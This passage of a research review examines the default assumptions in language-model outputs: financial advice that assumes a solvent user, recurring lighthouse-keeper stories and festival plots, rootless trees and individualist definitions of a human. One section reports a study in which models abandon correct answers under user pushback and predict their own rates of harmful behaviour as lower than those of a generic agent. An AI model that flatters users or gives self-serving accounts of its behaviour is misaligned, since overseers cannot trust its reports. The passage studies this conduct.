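The generated questions come closer to open discovery than the fixed list does. No researcher had to think of asking a first-time baker of pumpkin pie how many servings she wants. The models' instructions did give examples of what to ask about, including age, location, profession and expertise. But the models can go beyond those examples, since they produced a question about budget for the Swiss trip and money wasn't among them.

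Models that write the questions probably can't go very far beyond their own defaults. The published questions for the pumpkin pie cover diet, servings and baking time, but not whether the baker has an oven. A model that assumes an oven when it writes a recipe may well assume one when it writes questions about the recipe. GPT-4o was used at nearly every stage. It wrote questions, voted on them, chose the users' answers, selected the queries for the default analysis and wrote the responses being examined.

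Users are a less circular source of questions. In a study of incomplete research questions, Wen and colleagues collected 203 cases in which a researcher read an agent's answer and then asked again in different words. In 176 of them, the new version added information. The additions most often narrowed the scope, for example to a period, place or population (45% of the 176), but also supplied technical terms (37%) or preferences about the answer (33%). No model invented these categories, but the logs come from only three junior researchers, and people can add only the details they have noticed are missing.

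A vague itinerary that recommends "accommodation to fit your budget" is only slightly useful to any traveller, but its ratings would be about the same for all incomes. A model that planned carefully for everybody would also get similar ratings across incomes, so evaluators need to check how high the average rating is to distinguish the two.

Judging whether a plan fits a user also favours rich users, because an expensive plan excludes poor users but a cheap plan excludes almost nobody. If a model writes 50 expensive itineraries and 50 cheap ones, and the judge asks only whether the user could follow each one, a rich traveller can follow all 100 and a poor traveller only 50. The rich traveller gets much higher ratings even though the itineraries were evenly split. A judge who also marked down hostels for a luxury traveller would narrow the gap. The poor traveller is worse off, but her low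 score doesn't prove that the model assumed its user was rich.

### Income, jobs and bank accounts

Newer models show a similar pattern in advice about money. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, put 48 questions about finance and health to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions mentioned nothing about the user. An LLM judge then rated how safe each answer was, from 1 to 7, either for a generic user or for a specific person whose profile it could read. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice had written the profiles to represent low, medium and high vulnerability, which combined income and debt with health, isolation and similar burdens. These are the average scores for financial advice:

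| Model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |

When given no user profile, the judge gave scores between those for users of low and medium vulnerability. It evidently assumes by default that the user's finances are in reasonable order.

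Scores drop by about 2.5 points from low to high vulnerability, but the judge's instructions help to produce that drop. They let the judge add a point for users with strong resources and subtract one for users with many constraints, so up to two of the 2.5 points could come from that rule. Kempermann and colleagues also didn't validate the judge against human experts. The size of the drop is therefore not believable, though its direction is, since poorer and sicker people have less room for a mistake.

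In a second experiment, the prompt included up to five facts about the user. For financial questions, the first facts added were income, savings and debt, which people also said they would be most likely to mention. The average score for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to nearly 4, so the models could evidently do somewhat better for these users when given such facts.

Kempermann and colleagues describe a case that shows how such a default works. James, an invented profile, is a single father of two who earns $18,000 a year from deliveries and odd jobs, has no savings, and owes $3,500 on a credit card. The question is whether to invest a small inheritance or save it. The model's answer first tells the user to put the full amount in a high-yield savings account or a money market fund while he decides. Kempermann and colleagues point out that James's card charges more than 20% interest,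 while the savings account pays about 4%. If he kept $3,500 in the account for a year instead of paying off the card, he would lose at least (0.20 − 0.04) × $3,500 = $560.

The answer's next step is to pay off expensive debt, and to hold a larger emergency fund if the user's income varies. The answer also includes an offer to tailor the advice if he gives more details. But James's circumstances appear as exceptions, after the word "if", and the order of the steps suits somebody without card debt.

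Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues (2025) give the most direct numbers on the income a model assumes in *AI and Perception Biases in Investments*. They asked 1,272 Americans to rate stocks, bonds and cash, and divided them into eight groups by gender, age and income. They then gave GPT-4 the same survey in 150 separate runs, without describing any person, and matched each run to the group with the closest ratings. In 83% of the runs, the closest match was a group of young people with high incomes, who make up less than 30% of the population.

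GPT-4's ratings might have matched those of young, well-off people only because it favoured stocks, as they tend to. To test this, Fedyk and colleagues showed it a few made-up survey responses with the ratings reversed, so that the young and well-off preferred low-growth investments. GPT-4's ratings shifted the same way, which suggests that it was answering as that type of person rather than showing a fixed preference for stocks. The study is limited as evidence about advice because GPT-4 was filling in a survey, not helping a user. The matching method also had to assign each run to one of the eight groups, even if the run resembled none of them closely.

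A model can make default assumptions about what work to recommend, as well as about the user. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models favour AI-related options when asked for many kinds of advice, and that proprietary models do so almost every time. The models also overestimate salaries for AI jobs more than for closely matched jobs outside AI.

Other studies of financial advice start with users who have described themselves, so they are poor evidence about defaults. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) compares advice for men and women in India. Models more often pointed men towards jobs in nearby towns or local businesses, and women towards tailoring, tutoring or selling homemade products, which is stereotyping of a named group. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) used prompts in which about 1,000 American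 adults explained their finances to GPT-5.2. The advice often relied on simple rules and called for sharp cuts in spending after a job loss, even for households with enough savings to avoid them. The model had information about those savings, so it was applying a crude rule to a known case.

The available material on household resources is mostly illustrative. *SIM-UT* (2026), a method for testing medical chatbots with simulated patients, includes a scripted low-income woman who complains, in a mix of Swahili and English, that the chatbot keeps telling people to eat brown rice and oats when maize flour is what she can afford. Her complaint is realistic, but the script doesn't measure how often chatbots give such advice.

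None of these studies measures how often advice for an unspecified user requires a bank account, a regular payslip or an employer who pays into a pension, and published figures on this are hard to find. A researcher could adapt the method of Malaviya and colleagues by telling the judge one fact about the user, such as that they have no bank account, and asking which steps they couldn't carry out. In the answer about the inheritance, five of the seven steps need a bank or investment account. The answer adds "if eligible" to its advice about tax-free retirement accounts but includes no similar condition about having a bank account.

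## Recurring settings, jobs and plots in stories

Researchers list attributes such as country, income and age before reading any answers. With stories, they can instead leave the subject open, collect several thousand, and see which places, jobs and events recur. The prompt "Write a story" specifies almost nothing, so whatever the stories have in common comes from the model.

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) looked for recurring words, which a program can count. Rettberg and Wigers (2025) looked for a recurring plot in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, which required a person to read the stories. Both studies found small communities with an old-fashioned way of life. It is much less clear that the models treat this way of life as normal.

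### Letting the stories supply the words

Hamilton and Mimno sent four models five versions of the same request, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story". The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each model answered each version 1,000 times, for a total of 20,000 stories averaging 640 words. Using small models kept the cost to $180, and Hamilton and Mimno report that larger models from the same families write similar stories.

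Next, Hamilton and Mimno used GPT-5.4-nano to copy the characters' first names, the settings and the professions word for word from every story, and checked that each phrase occurred in the story. This *open-vocabulary extraction* doesn't need a list of jobs chosen in advance, so it can find "clockmaker" even if no researcher had thought of clockmakers. But the three categories are as fixed as the axes of a closed-list audit, so the method would never reveal a pattern outside them, such as all the characters owning their homes.

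Hamilton and Mimno then shortened the lists. If a story's settings were "lighthouse" and "fishing village", for example, they split the phrases into single words and kept only "lighthouse", the most common of those words across all the stories. They also dropped words that only one of the four models had used and removed some that made no sense, which left 663 candidates: 247 places, 71 names and 345 professions.

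Keeping one word per slot makes the leading words look more dominant than they are, because a village with a lighthouse counts only as a lighthouse. "Village" is still recorded as the setting of 21% of the stories, and the share that contain one is presumably higher. The extraction also records only what a story states. A woman who mends clocks for the whole valley has no profession in the data if the story never calls her a clockmaker. The extraction found no profession in about 4,200 of the stories.

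### From 663 words to 11

Hamilton and Mimno used *changepoint analysis*, which looks for the places where a series of numbers changes its behaviour, to find the most important candidates. Their series is a coverage curve, which ranks the words in one category from most to least common and shows the share of stories that contain the first word, at least one of the first two, at least one of the first three, and so on. The curve climbs fast while each new word adds many new stories, and then it flattens.

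Here is an invented example with 100 stories and six places. "Lighthouse" covers 40 stories. "Village" adds 36 that have no lighthouse, "harbour" adds 8 more, "attic" 6, "forest" 5 and "station" 5. A changepoint program tries out different cuts in this list. For each one it adds up the squared distances between the numbers and the average of their group, and then adds a fixed penalty for every cut. Without the penalty, it could always get a perfect score by putting each word in a group of its own. These are some of the possibilities, with a penalty of 20:

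| Where the program cuts | Squared distances | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1,379 | 0 | 1,379 |
| After "lighthouse" | 726 | 20 | 746 |
| After "village" | 14 | 20 | 34 |
| After "harbour" | 609 | 20 | 629 |
| After "lighthouse" and after "village" | 6 | 40 | 46 |

The single cut after "village" has the lowest total, so "lighthouse" and "village" would be the core words. This result depends on the penalty, which the researcher sets. With a penalty of 5, three cuts give the lowest total, and "lighthouse" is alone in the first group. Hamilton and Mimno used a published algorithm that works on this principle, but they don't report the penalty.

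Names, places and professions were analyzed separately, and the first group in each category was taken as the core. The core has 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the place "lighthouse", and the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of these words appears in 88.3% of the stories. Including the second group in each category adds 50 words and raises the share to 98%.

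Some of the 11 words in the core are less common than words outside it. "Village" appears in 21% of stories and the name Marcus in 9%, but neither is in the core, while six of the seven core professions each appear in only 1.9% to 6.6% of stories. This happens because the curve for professions bends much further down its list than the curve for places. The 88.3% therefore depends partly on where the algorithm cut, although any sensible cut would keep "lighthouse" and "keeper".

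"Lighthouse" occurs in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. Hamilton and Mimno report that the three words appear "in some combination" in 66.6%. This must mean at least one of the three, because their shares add up to 125.8%, so at most 62.9% of the stories could contain two or more. Many of the stories contain "lighthouse" but not "Elias".

A breakdown by model shows why. The table gives occurrences per million words, with 2,700 English novels from 2007 to 2021 for comparison.

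| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |
| baker | 0 | 36 | 299 | 66 | 20 |

Elias, the character in the lighthouse, appears mainly in Gemini's stories. GPT-5.4-Mini uses the name Mara more often, and OLMo uses Elara. Claude hardly uses any of the three names, although it titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". All four models overuse the lighthouse setting by a factor of more than 200. A name could be an accident of one company's training, but that explanation works less well for a setting shared by models from four organisations.

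### A plot that somebody had to read for

Word counts don't capture what happens in a story. The extraction would return the same three words whether a keeper saved his village or burned it down.

In January 2025, Rettberg and Wigers studied plots by having OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in total. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential American story", with the nationality changed for each country. They included the word "potential" because early tests without it often produced summaries of existing novels. They also generated 50 stories without specifying a nationality, but their analysis concentrates on the others.

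The prompts name a country, so the fjords in the Norwegian stories and the olive trees in the Palestinian ones are stereotypes about a named group rather than default assumptions. The prompts leave the plot open, but according to Rettberg and Wigers it is nearly always the same. The main character lives in a small town or village, or comes home to one from the city. The place is in trouble, perhaps because the young people are leaving or a developer wants to tear down the old buildings. She reconnects people with their traditions, usually by organising a festival or other community event, and the trouble passes.

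The American version is full of trains, and 23 of the 50 titles begin with "The Last Train". In the Norwegian version, the heroine meets a guardian spirit in the forest, who warns her that people and nature are out of balance. In a Ghanaian story, elders complain that the young are lost in their smartphones, until the heroine teaches everyone the traditional dances. Rettberg and Wigers point out that Norway's best-known folktales have almost the opposite plot. Their hero, Askeladden, leaves his family to seek his fortune, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

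The researchers found this plot through close reading, most of which Rettberg did herself. She read all the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli stories and sampled those of many other countries, while colleagues from various countries read stories about places they knew. She marked the events that the Norwegian stories shared, then drew the diagram of their plot by hand. The researchers used word counts and machine-written summaries only to navigate the collection.

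Reading the stories lets a researcher notice things she wasn't looking for, which a list of slots doesn't, but other people can't easily check her results. Rettberg and Wigers say that "most" stories from a country follow the plot, but they give no count for the whole collection, and no second reader labelled the same stories independently. They stopped finding new kinds of content after about ten stories per country. Ten stories will reveal a dominant plot, but if one story in ten has a different plot, there is a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that none of the first ten will have it.

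The July 2025 version of Rettberg and Wigers' article was also still awaiting peer review. Its publisher, Open Research Europe, invites reviewers only after publication. According to the European Research Council's *Open Research Europe short introduction for ERC grantees* (2024), databases such as Scopus index an article only once it has two approvals, or one approval and two approvals with reservations. The stories are public, so anyone who doubts that the plot recurs can count how often it appears in a random sample.

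More seriously, the prompt itself may have caused the similarity, as the researchers acknowledge. A request for "a Norwegian story" could easily be read as a request for a story about being Norwegian, and heritage is a natural subject for that. Hamilton and Mimno's prompts mention no nationality and still produced villages, lighthouses and clockmakers. This makes it less likely that the prompt explains everything, but Hamilton and Mimno didn't examine plots, so the prompt could still explain the festival.

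The plot also varies by language and genre. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) had Chinese models continue the openings of novels and found that they were just as repetitive but followed a different formula, in which the hero sets out, conquers the enemy and triumphs.

### Work and society in the stories

The findings of Hamilton and Mimno and of Rettberg and Wigers imply a fairly consistent economy, though neither pair set out to describe one. Hamilton and Mimno call the setting "idyllic, pre-modern". Besides the core professions, they mention blacksmiths, innkeepers and people who look after old things, such as restorers, collectors and caretakers. Most of these jobs suit someone who works with their hands, alone or nearly alone, for neighbours they know by name. None of the core professions belongs to a factory, a warehouse or a hospital. Even the lighthouse keeper is romanticised,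 since real keepers were mostly salaried employees of a public authority, and automation has ended nearly all of those posts.

The American stories of gpt-4o-mini contrast this kind of town with the city, which stands for ambition and stress. The heroine gives up her city career and stays in the town as an artist, a writer or a community organiser. Rettberg and Wigers' outline of the plot includes no step in which she works out how to support herself with that work.

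The most interesting assumption is about why a town declines. People are leaving, she organises a harvest festival, and they stop leaving. This ending makes sense only if they were leaving because they had lost touch with one another and with their past. If they were leaving because the mill had closed, a festival wouldn't bring back the wages. The story doesn't have to state this theory of decline. It is a *required* default, like the ample food money in the dinner plans, and a reader can find it by asking what must be true for the ending to make sense, but not by extracting names, places and jobs.

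Something similar happens to political conflict. The opponent in an Israeli story may be a developer who wants to replace an olive grove with hotels, or masked people who try to destroy an artwork about peace. Two friends from different communities win their neighbours over by telling stories or making art together. Soldiers appear in the Palestinian stories, and one of those stories ends without a resolution, but people there also mostly respond with festivals, murals and tree planting. Rettberg and Wigers suspect that filtered training data and safety training are partly responsible, which seems plausible, since developers train models to avoid content about violence and extremism.

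The evidence that these stories prefer stability to change is mixed. Rettberg and Wigers found no character development in them. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) compared characters in human stories with those of eight models, including gpt-4o-mini, which Rettberg and Wigers also used. It found that the models' characters were more likely to be dynamic, meaning that they change. The two findings may be compatible if the community stays stable while the character changes, as when a woman gives up the city for her home town so that the town can stay the same. A study that scored only characters would miss that stability.

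### Comparing the stories with human ones

A pattern in a model's stories may also be common in human fiction, so human fiction serves as a baseline. Hamilton and Mimno's comparison with novels makes it unlikely that the lighthouse came from there. The name "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in the novels. They also examined 272,600 amateur stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories based on premises that others post, and a lighthouse appears in 0.09% of them.

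That last comparison is somewhat unfair because the people were responding to premises, while the models could write about anything. A person given a premise about a spaceship has little reason to include a lighthouse. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, used the same forum but gave the models the same premises as the people. They took 44 premises, each with two human stories of 200 to 300 words, and had ten models write two stories for each premise.

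They then compared stories in threes, judging which of two candidate stories had a narrative closer to that of a reference story. Human annotators in India and Nigeria did this for 100 triplets and agreed with each other 86% of the time. For the full set of 53,240 triplets, Thennal D K and Hatzel had GPT-5 break each story into themes, actions and outcomes, and measured how similar these were. The automatic choices matched the annotators' 82% of the time.

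For most of the models, a candidate from the same model as the reference won in 80% to 90% of cases. When the reference was a human story, the other human story for that premise won in only 30.8%. Both figures would be near 50% if people and models wrote equally varied stories of the same general kind.

The 30.8% seems odd at first, because it means that a person's story tends to resemble a machine's more than another person's. There is a simple geometrical reason why this can happen. Picture each story as a point, with human stories scattered around a centre μ, and let σ² be the average squared distance between a human story and the centre. For two independent human stories h and h′,

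$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - h' \rVert^2 = 2\sigma^2 \qquad \text{while} \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mu \rVert^2 = \sigma^2$$

A writer who always produced the average story would write stories closer to each person's than people's stories are to one another. Thennal D K and Hatzel think the most capable models approach this "mean" narrative. The small OLMo models did not, and their stories differed completely from the human ones, in much the same way each time.

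Two stories from one model may be more alike than stories from two people partly because they have the same writer, since a single novelist also repeats herself. But stories from different models also resemble one another, in a way that stories from different people don't. In the annotated sample, when the reference came from one model and the candidates came from another model and a person, the annotators picked the other model's story in 91% of their judgements.

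### Why simple remedies fail

A user who is tired of lighthouses might raise the *temperature*, a setting that makes the choice of each word more random. A model gives every possible next word a score z, and the probability of a word is proportional to

$$e^{z/T}$$

where T is the temperature. Thennal D K and Hatzel tried values from 0.2 to 1.0 on three versions of OLMo, saved at different stages of its *post-training*, the later phase in which developers teach a model to give the answers they prefer. Only the earliest version responded. The share of cases in which its own story won fell from 99.2% to 76.9%, and its stories still rarely resembled a human one. The later versions barely changed.

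The formula suggests why raising the temperature may add little variety to a model's stories. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examined prompts for which every option should come up equally often. The models picked the same option more than 94% of the time, and the scores of competing options were sometimes more than 14 apart. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 14 gives odds of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million to one. Doubling the temperature reduces the odds to e⁷, or about 1,100 to one, but a user who asks for a dozen stories would almost certainly not notice the difference.

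Thennal D K and Hatzel also tried *negative prompting*. They gave each model in turn all the earlier stories for the premise, including those by other models, and told it to write something as different as possible. The stories became a little less repetitive but remained much closer to each other than to human ones. The judge for this experiment and the temperature test was a small trained model that matched the human annotators only 77% of the time, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall result.

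Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, gave each of 20 models a list of its 20 most common character names and told it not to use them. The models largely stopped using those names but began repeating others. One model, Gemma, named 44 characters Hemlock. Another method, which counts names across stories and rejects any that become too common, reduced repetition by 95%. But when the researchers left out the pictograms they normally supplied as story elements, the stories grew more alike whatever the characters were called, which a measure of names alone would not have detected.

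### Is a frequent detail a normal one?

The lighthouse is a default assumption, since no prompt specified one. Its frequency alone can't show whether it is also *unmarked*, meaning that the model treats it as normal.

Markedness even suggests the opposite, since writers tend to name what is unusual, as they did in the frugal dinner plans. Fiction strengthens this habit because a story needs something worth telling. A man who has lived alone in a tower for forty years gets a story because he is unusual, just as "male nurse" gets an adjective because a male nurse is considered unusual. On this view, the stated job is the wrong place to look for the norm, and details the story leaves unexplained, such as who pays the keeper, are better evidence.

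Several findings support the idea that the lighthouse keeper is a genre convention. *CASPER in the Machine* found that characters written by models are more stylised and symbolic than those written by humans, and connects this with hidden themes and takeaway lessons. A fable with a moral can use a miller or a woodcutter without implying that the reader knows any. Character names also support the idea. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared the names models used most with civil registers. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common generated names was among the five most common real ones. In French, Leo was the most common name on both lists, but it accounted for 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of the births.

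Models give people different jobs when asked to describe them rather than tell a story. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) had models invent social roles and compared the occupations with worldwide employment estimates. The models favoured jobs such as software engineer, product manager and schoolteacher. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), which also tested gpt-4o-mini, "teacher" and "graphic designer" were among the five most common jobs for almost every demographic group. Neither study reports the seaside craftsmen found in stories. This suggests that the models do not have a single picture of ordinary working life, since they produce clockmakers for one prompt and product managers for another.

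The training data is also evidence against a simple link between frequency and normality. Most developers keep their models' training data private, but OLMo's is open, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it. Only about 4% of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data contain any core word. Many of the others are fan fiction or contain adult material. Hamilton and Mimno speculate, but haven't tested, that training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and sexual content, and that the lighthouse stories are what remains. If they are right, Elias appears often because he is a safe choice, regardless of whether he is typical.

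In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) tested an extreme case by giving 16 models near-empty openings, such as "Actually," without the usual chat formatting. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models continued with programming in 27.1% of cases and mathematics in 24.6%. These percentages are not good evidence that the models assume people normally spend half their day on such work.

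"Normal" can mean proper as well as common. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) prompted a model for the average value of something, its ideal value, and a sample. The samples often shifted from the reported average towards the ideal. A story in which a village recovers by holding a festival could be a sample of this kind. It would then show how the model's training depicts a good community, even if the model's answer to a direct question would be that few towns recover that way.

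Genre explains the lighthouse better than it explains the plot. A short story doesn't need traditions to solve economic problems, and gpt-4o-mini used that solution for countries with very different literatures. A few experiments, all on the same model, could show whether the assumption appears only in fiction.

A researcher could test whether the recurring jobs are a genre habit by changing the genre and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. She could request "a realistic story about an ordinary working day", a crime story and a local newspaper report, and label the jobs in each. If the share of lighthouse keepers and clockmakers falls to almost nothing outside the plain "Write a story", they are a genre habit. She could also ask the model how many of 1,000 adults in a coastal town do each job. An estimate close to real employment figures would show that the model can describe ordinary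 work accurately but doesn't write stories about it.

Minor characters' jobs would also be informative, because writers choose a hero's job to be interesting but give minor characters jobs that seem normal. If the neighbours, parents and passers-by are also bakers and fishermen, and none of them has a boss or pays rent, that would be stronger evidence of a real assumption about ordinary life. Human-written stories would be needed for comparison, since many human authors also leave out rent.

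The most important experiment for users would test whether the model's advice relies on the same assumptions as its stories. A researcher could pose as the mayor of a small town whose young people are moving away, ask the model what to do, and compare its answers with the plots it writes. If most plans begin with a heritage festival and few address where the jobs went, the stories' assumption about why towns decline also shapes the advice.

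## What answers about trees and humans leave out

Counting words can show that lighthouses recur in a model's stories, but it can't reveal what is missing from all of them unless someone already expects it to be there. In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for such absences by reading outputs closely. Their first example is a picture of a tree.

### A tree without roots

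Nava Haghighi, a doctoral student at Stanford, had a tree with roots in mind when she asked ChatGPT for a picture of a tree. She got a single trunk with spreading branches and no roots. She then tried "I'm from Iran, make me a picture of a tree". The new tree had stereotypical Iranian patterns and stood in a desert, still without roots, according to *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. Roots appeared only when she put "everything in the world is connected" before the request.

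In terms of Minsky's frames, "I'm from Iran" put new values into the picture's slots for decoration and landscape, whereas the sentence about connection changed which slots the picture had. If a tree is something joined to its surroundings, the picture needs a slot for the place where they join.

The roots may be missing simply because they grow underground and photographs seldom show them. The model may have learned how trees look to a person standing nearby, without learning any particular idea of what a tree is. That viewpoint is still a default, though a less important one. The third prompt also almost asked for a picture of connection, and roots are an obvious way to draw that.

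A researcher could separate these explanations by generating 100 pictures for each prompt and adding a control such as "everything in the world is beautiful". If roots appeared in the control pictures as well, the idea of connection would explain little of why the model draws them. Perhaps any lofty sentence makes the model draw a poster-style tree with roots.

### Values and assumptions about what exists

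*Ontology* is the philosophical study of what exists. Haghighi and colleagues use the word for assumptions about what exists, which limit what people think to say or ask. They contrast these with the *values* that most research on bias examines, such as whether an output is fair or harmful. An audit of values would flag the desert as a stereotype, since northern Iran has dense forests. A developer could respond with greener Iranian trees and still show every one as a lone trunk. Nobody would object to the lone trunks, because they treat no group worse than another.

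Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, argue that "bias" fits such cases badly because it means deviation from a standard. A law or a benchmark can supply the standard for a hiring decision, but open-ended writing has none, and there is no correct share of trees with roots. They discuss rules that require people to use their real names online. One can ask whether such a rule treats groups equally, but the rule already contains a position on what a real name is. They would rather ask what position a model's text comes from. This approach doesn't assume that a neutral tree exists, but a researcher still has to decide which of the countless things missing from a picture deserve attention.

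An assumption about what exists can shape ordinary advice. Suppose a user asks whether to take a job in another city. A model that treats a person as a separate individual might compare salaries, rents and career prospects, and list "distance from your parents" as a drawback. In some families the parents, the brothers and the person with the offer would all expect to make that decision together. The advice has no blank where the user could type "we decide these things as a family", in the way that she could type "Canada" into a question about taxes. She would have to object to how the answer sets up the problem. (This example is constructed, and Haghighi and colleagues didn't test advice of this kind.)

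They propose four orientations for examining an output or a system, which work as questions:

- *Pluralism* asks which other accounts of a thing are possible. A botanist might imagine a tree exchanging minerals with fungi, and a spiritual healer might imagine trees whispering to one another. A computer scientist may think first of a binary tree, a diagram in which each branch splits into at most two. ChatGPT's lone trunk is one tree among these.
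- *Groundedness* asks whose life and experience an account comes from. The desert tree draws on a general idea of Iran, and it wasn't the tree that the person who typed the prompt had in mind.
- *Liveliness* asks whether an account can change. Generative Agents, a simulated town that Haghighi and colleagues also examined, gives each memory an importance score at the moment of storing it. Breakfast with a father would keep its low score even if he died the next day.
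- *Enactment* asks what an account brings about once people build on it. The developers of the same town tested how believably human its inhabitants were. Anyone who later designs a system to do well on that test also adopts its idea of a human.

### "What is a human?"

For their first analysis, Haghighi and colleagues asked four chatbots 14 questions: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Bard (now Gemini). Some questions asked what an ontology is or probed the assumptions behind an answer, and others asked the chatbot to assess its own limits. The researchers asked each chatbot each question once, for a total of 56 answers, and sent some follow-up prompts. At least two of the researchers then read the answers closely.

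When asked "What is a human?", Bard included the caveat that "no single answer is universally accepted across all cultures, philosophies, and disciplines". Some other answers had similar caveats, but every definition the chatbots gave described humans as biological individuals. Bard described humans as "interconnected beings" only after a prompt that explicitly mentioned non-Western philosophies.

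Most audits would have passed Bard's first answer. It contains no insults and includes the caveat that people disagree, and a program that counted mentions of culture would have rated it as attentive to culture. A reader has to know of another definition to notice the gap, such as the one from *ubuntu*, a southern African tradition often summed up as "a person is a person through other people". On that view, a person's relationships are part of what makes them a person, so a definition based only on the species *Homo sapiens* leaves out something essential.

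Developers often have one model criticise another's output against a stated value, such as harmlessness, and then revise it. Haghighi and colleagues asked the questions about limits to find out whether the same procedure could catch assumptions about what exists.

The chatbots could name other traditions, but they sorted Western thought into types such as "individualist", "humanist" and "rationalist", and put everything else under headings like "Indigenous ontologies" and "African ontologies". A heading that broad covers *ubuntu* and many unrelated ideas, so a user learns that alternatives exist but not what they claim. Stanford HAI describes the alternatives as non-specific and mythologised.

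The article also concludes that current architectures cannot bring out the many perspectives in their training data. That is too strong, because Bard gave the relational definition when asked. The narrower problem is that someone had to know to ask for it. Unlike a critic told to look for harm, which has a named standard to apply, a critic told to look for unstated assumptions must also find the standard.

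### Can a model report its own assumptions?

Asking a model about its defaults would be the easiest way to find them, if the answers were about that model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models could predict their own behaviour. They used nine evaluations to measure how often 12 model set-ups from six companies and laboratories did things such as dropping a correct answer when a user pushed back, and they asked each model to predict its own rates. The table gives the correlations between the predicted and measured rates.

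| What the model received | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The answers were no less informative when the question left out the model itself. The self-reports were also flattering, with models estimating their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below a generic agent's. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure in any exam subject, but its actual rate of doing so varied by subject.

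These experiments concern behaviour, so they bear on unstated assumptions only by analogy. If the analogy holds, a model asked what its recipe took for granted will mostly describe what AI assistants' recipes take for granted in general. That could still be useful, because many defaults are common to several models, and the description might well mention that recipes assume the reader has an oven. It would be least reliable for an assumption found in only one model. The researcher still has to check the recipes.

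Blandfort and Pawar got better results from indirect questions. When they described two situations and asked in which one the behaviour was more likely, the correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.22. Someone looking for defaults could similarly show a model two of its own recipes and ask which would be harder to follow in a hostel kitchen. But that question already mentions the hostel kitchen, so the model no longer has to name the assumption itself.

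### Assumptions in the design around the model

In their second analysis, Haghighi and colleagues examined a system built around a language model. Joon Sung Park and colleagues published Generative Agents in 2023. It is a small simulated town whose 25 inhabitants talk, make plans and remember, with a language model writing what each one does. The model can't read an inhabitant's whole history every time, so the program selects memories by a score:

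$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{relevance} + \text{importance}$$

The program scales each part to between 0 and 1. Recency falls as time passes, and relevance measures how closely a memory matches the current situation. The language model rates the event's importance from 1 to 10, with brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10.

Here is an invented case in which somebody asks an inhabitant who matters most in her life.

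| Memory | Recency | Relevance | Importance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast with her mother yesterday | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| A break-up two weeks ago | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

If the program has room for only one memory, it selects the break-up, and she talks about her former boyfriend. Without the importance column, breakfast would score higher, 1.5 to 0.8. She may have eaten with her mother 300 times, but the program scores each breakfast as a separate minor event. Another part of the system, called reflection, has the model draw general conclusions from recent memories, and the model might conclude that she and her mother are close. However, reflection starts only after enough importance points have built up, so it relies on the same ratings.

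Haghighi and colleagues question who decides what is important in a human life. Part of the answer is the language model, which does the rating. A different model might give breakfast a 6. But changing the model wouldn't change the design's assumption that a life is a series of separate events, each with its own number. An audit of the model's answers to "What is a human?" wouldn't find that assumption, because it is in the program. The assumption may not be a bad one, since the program needs some rule for choosing memories, and a rule compatible with every view of human life probably couldn't choose any.

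The evaluation is weaker evidence. People ranked interview answers by how believable they were, and the simulated inhabitants did better than the human participants. Stanford HAI asks whether definitions of human behaviour have become so narrow that real people don't meet them. But the human participants were paid crowdworkers, who watched a replay of an inhabitant's life and then answered in that inhabitant's voice. They may have ranked lower because playing a simulated character convincingly takes a lot of effort for modest pay, so their ranking is poor evidence that the test's idea of a human excludes real people.

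### How far a close reading can be trusted

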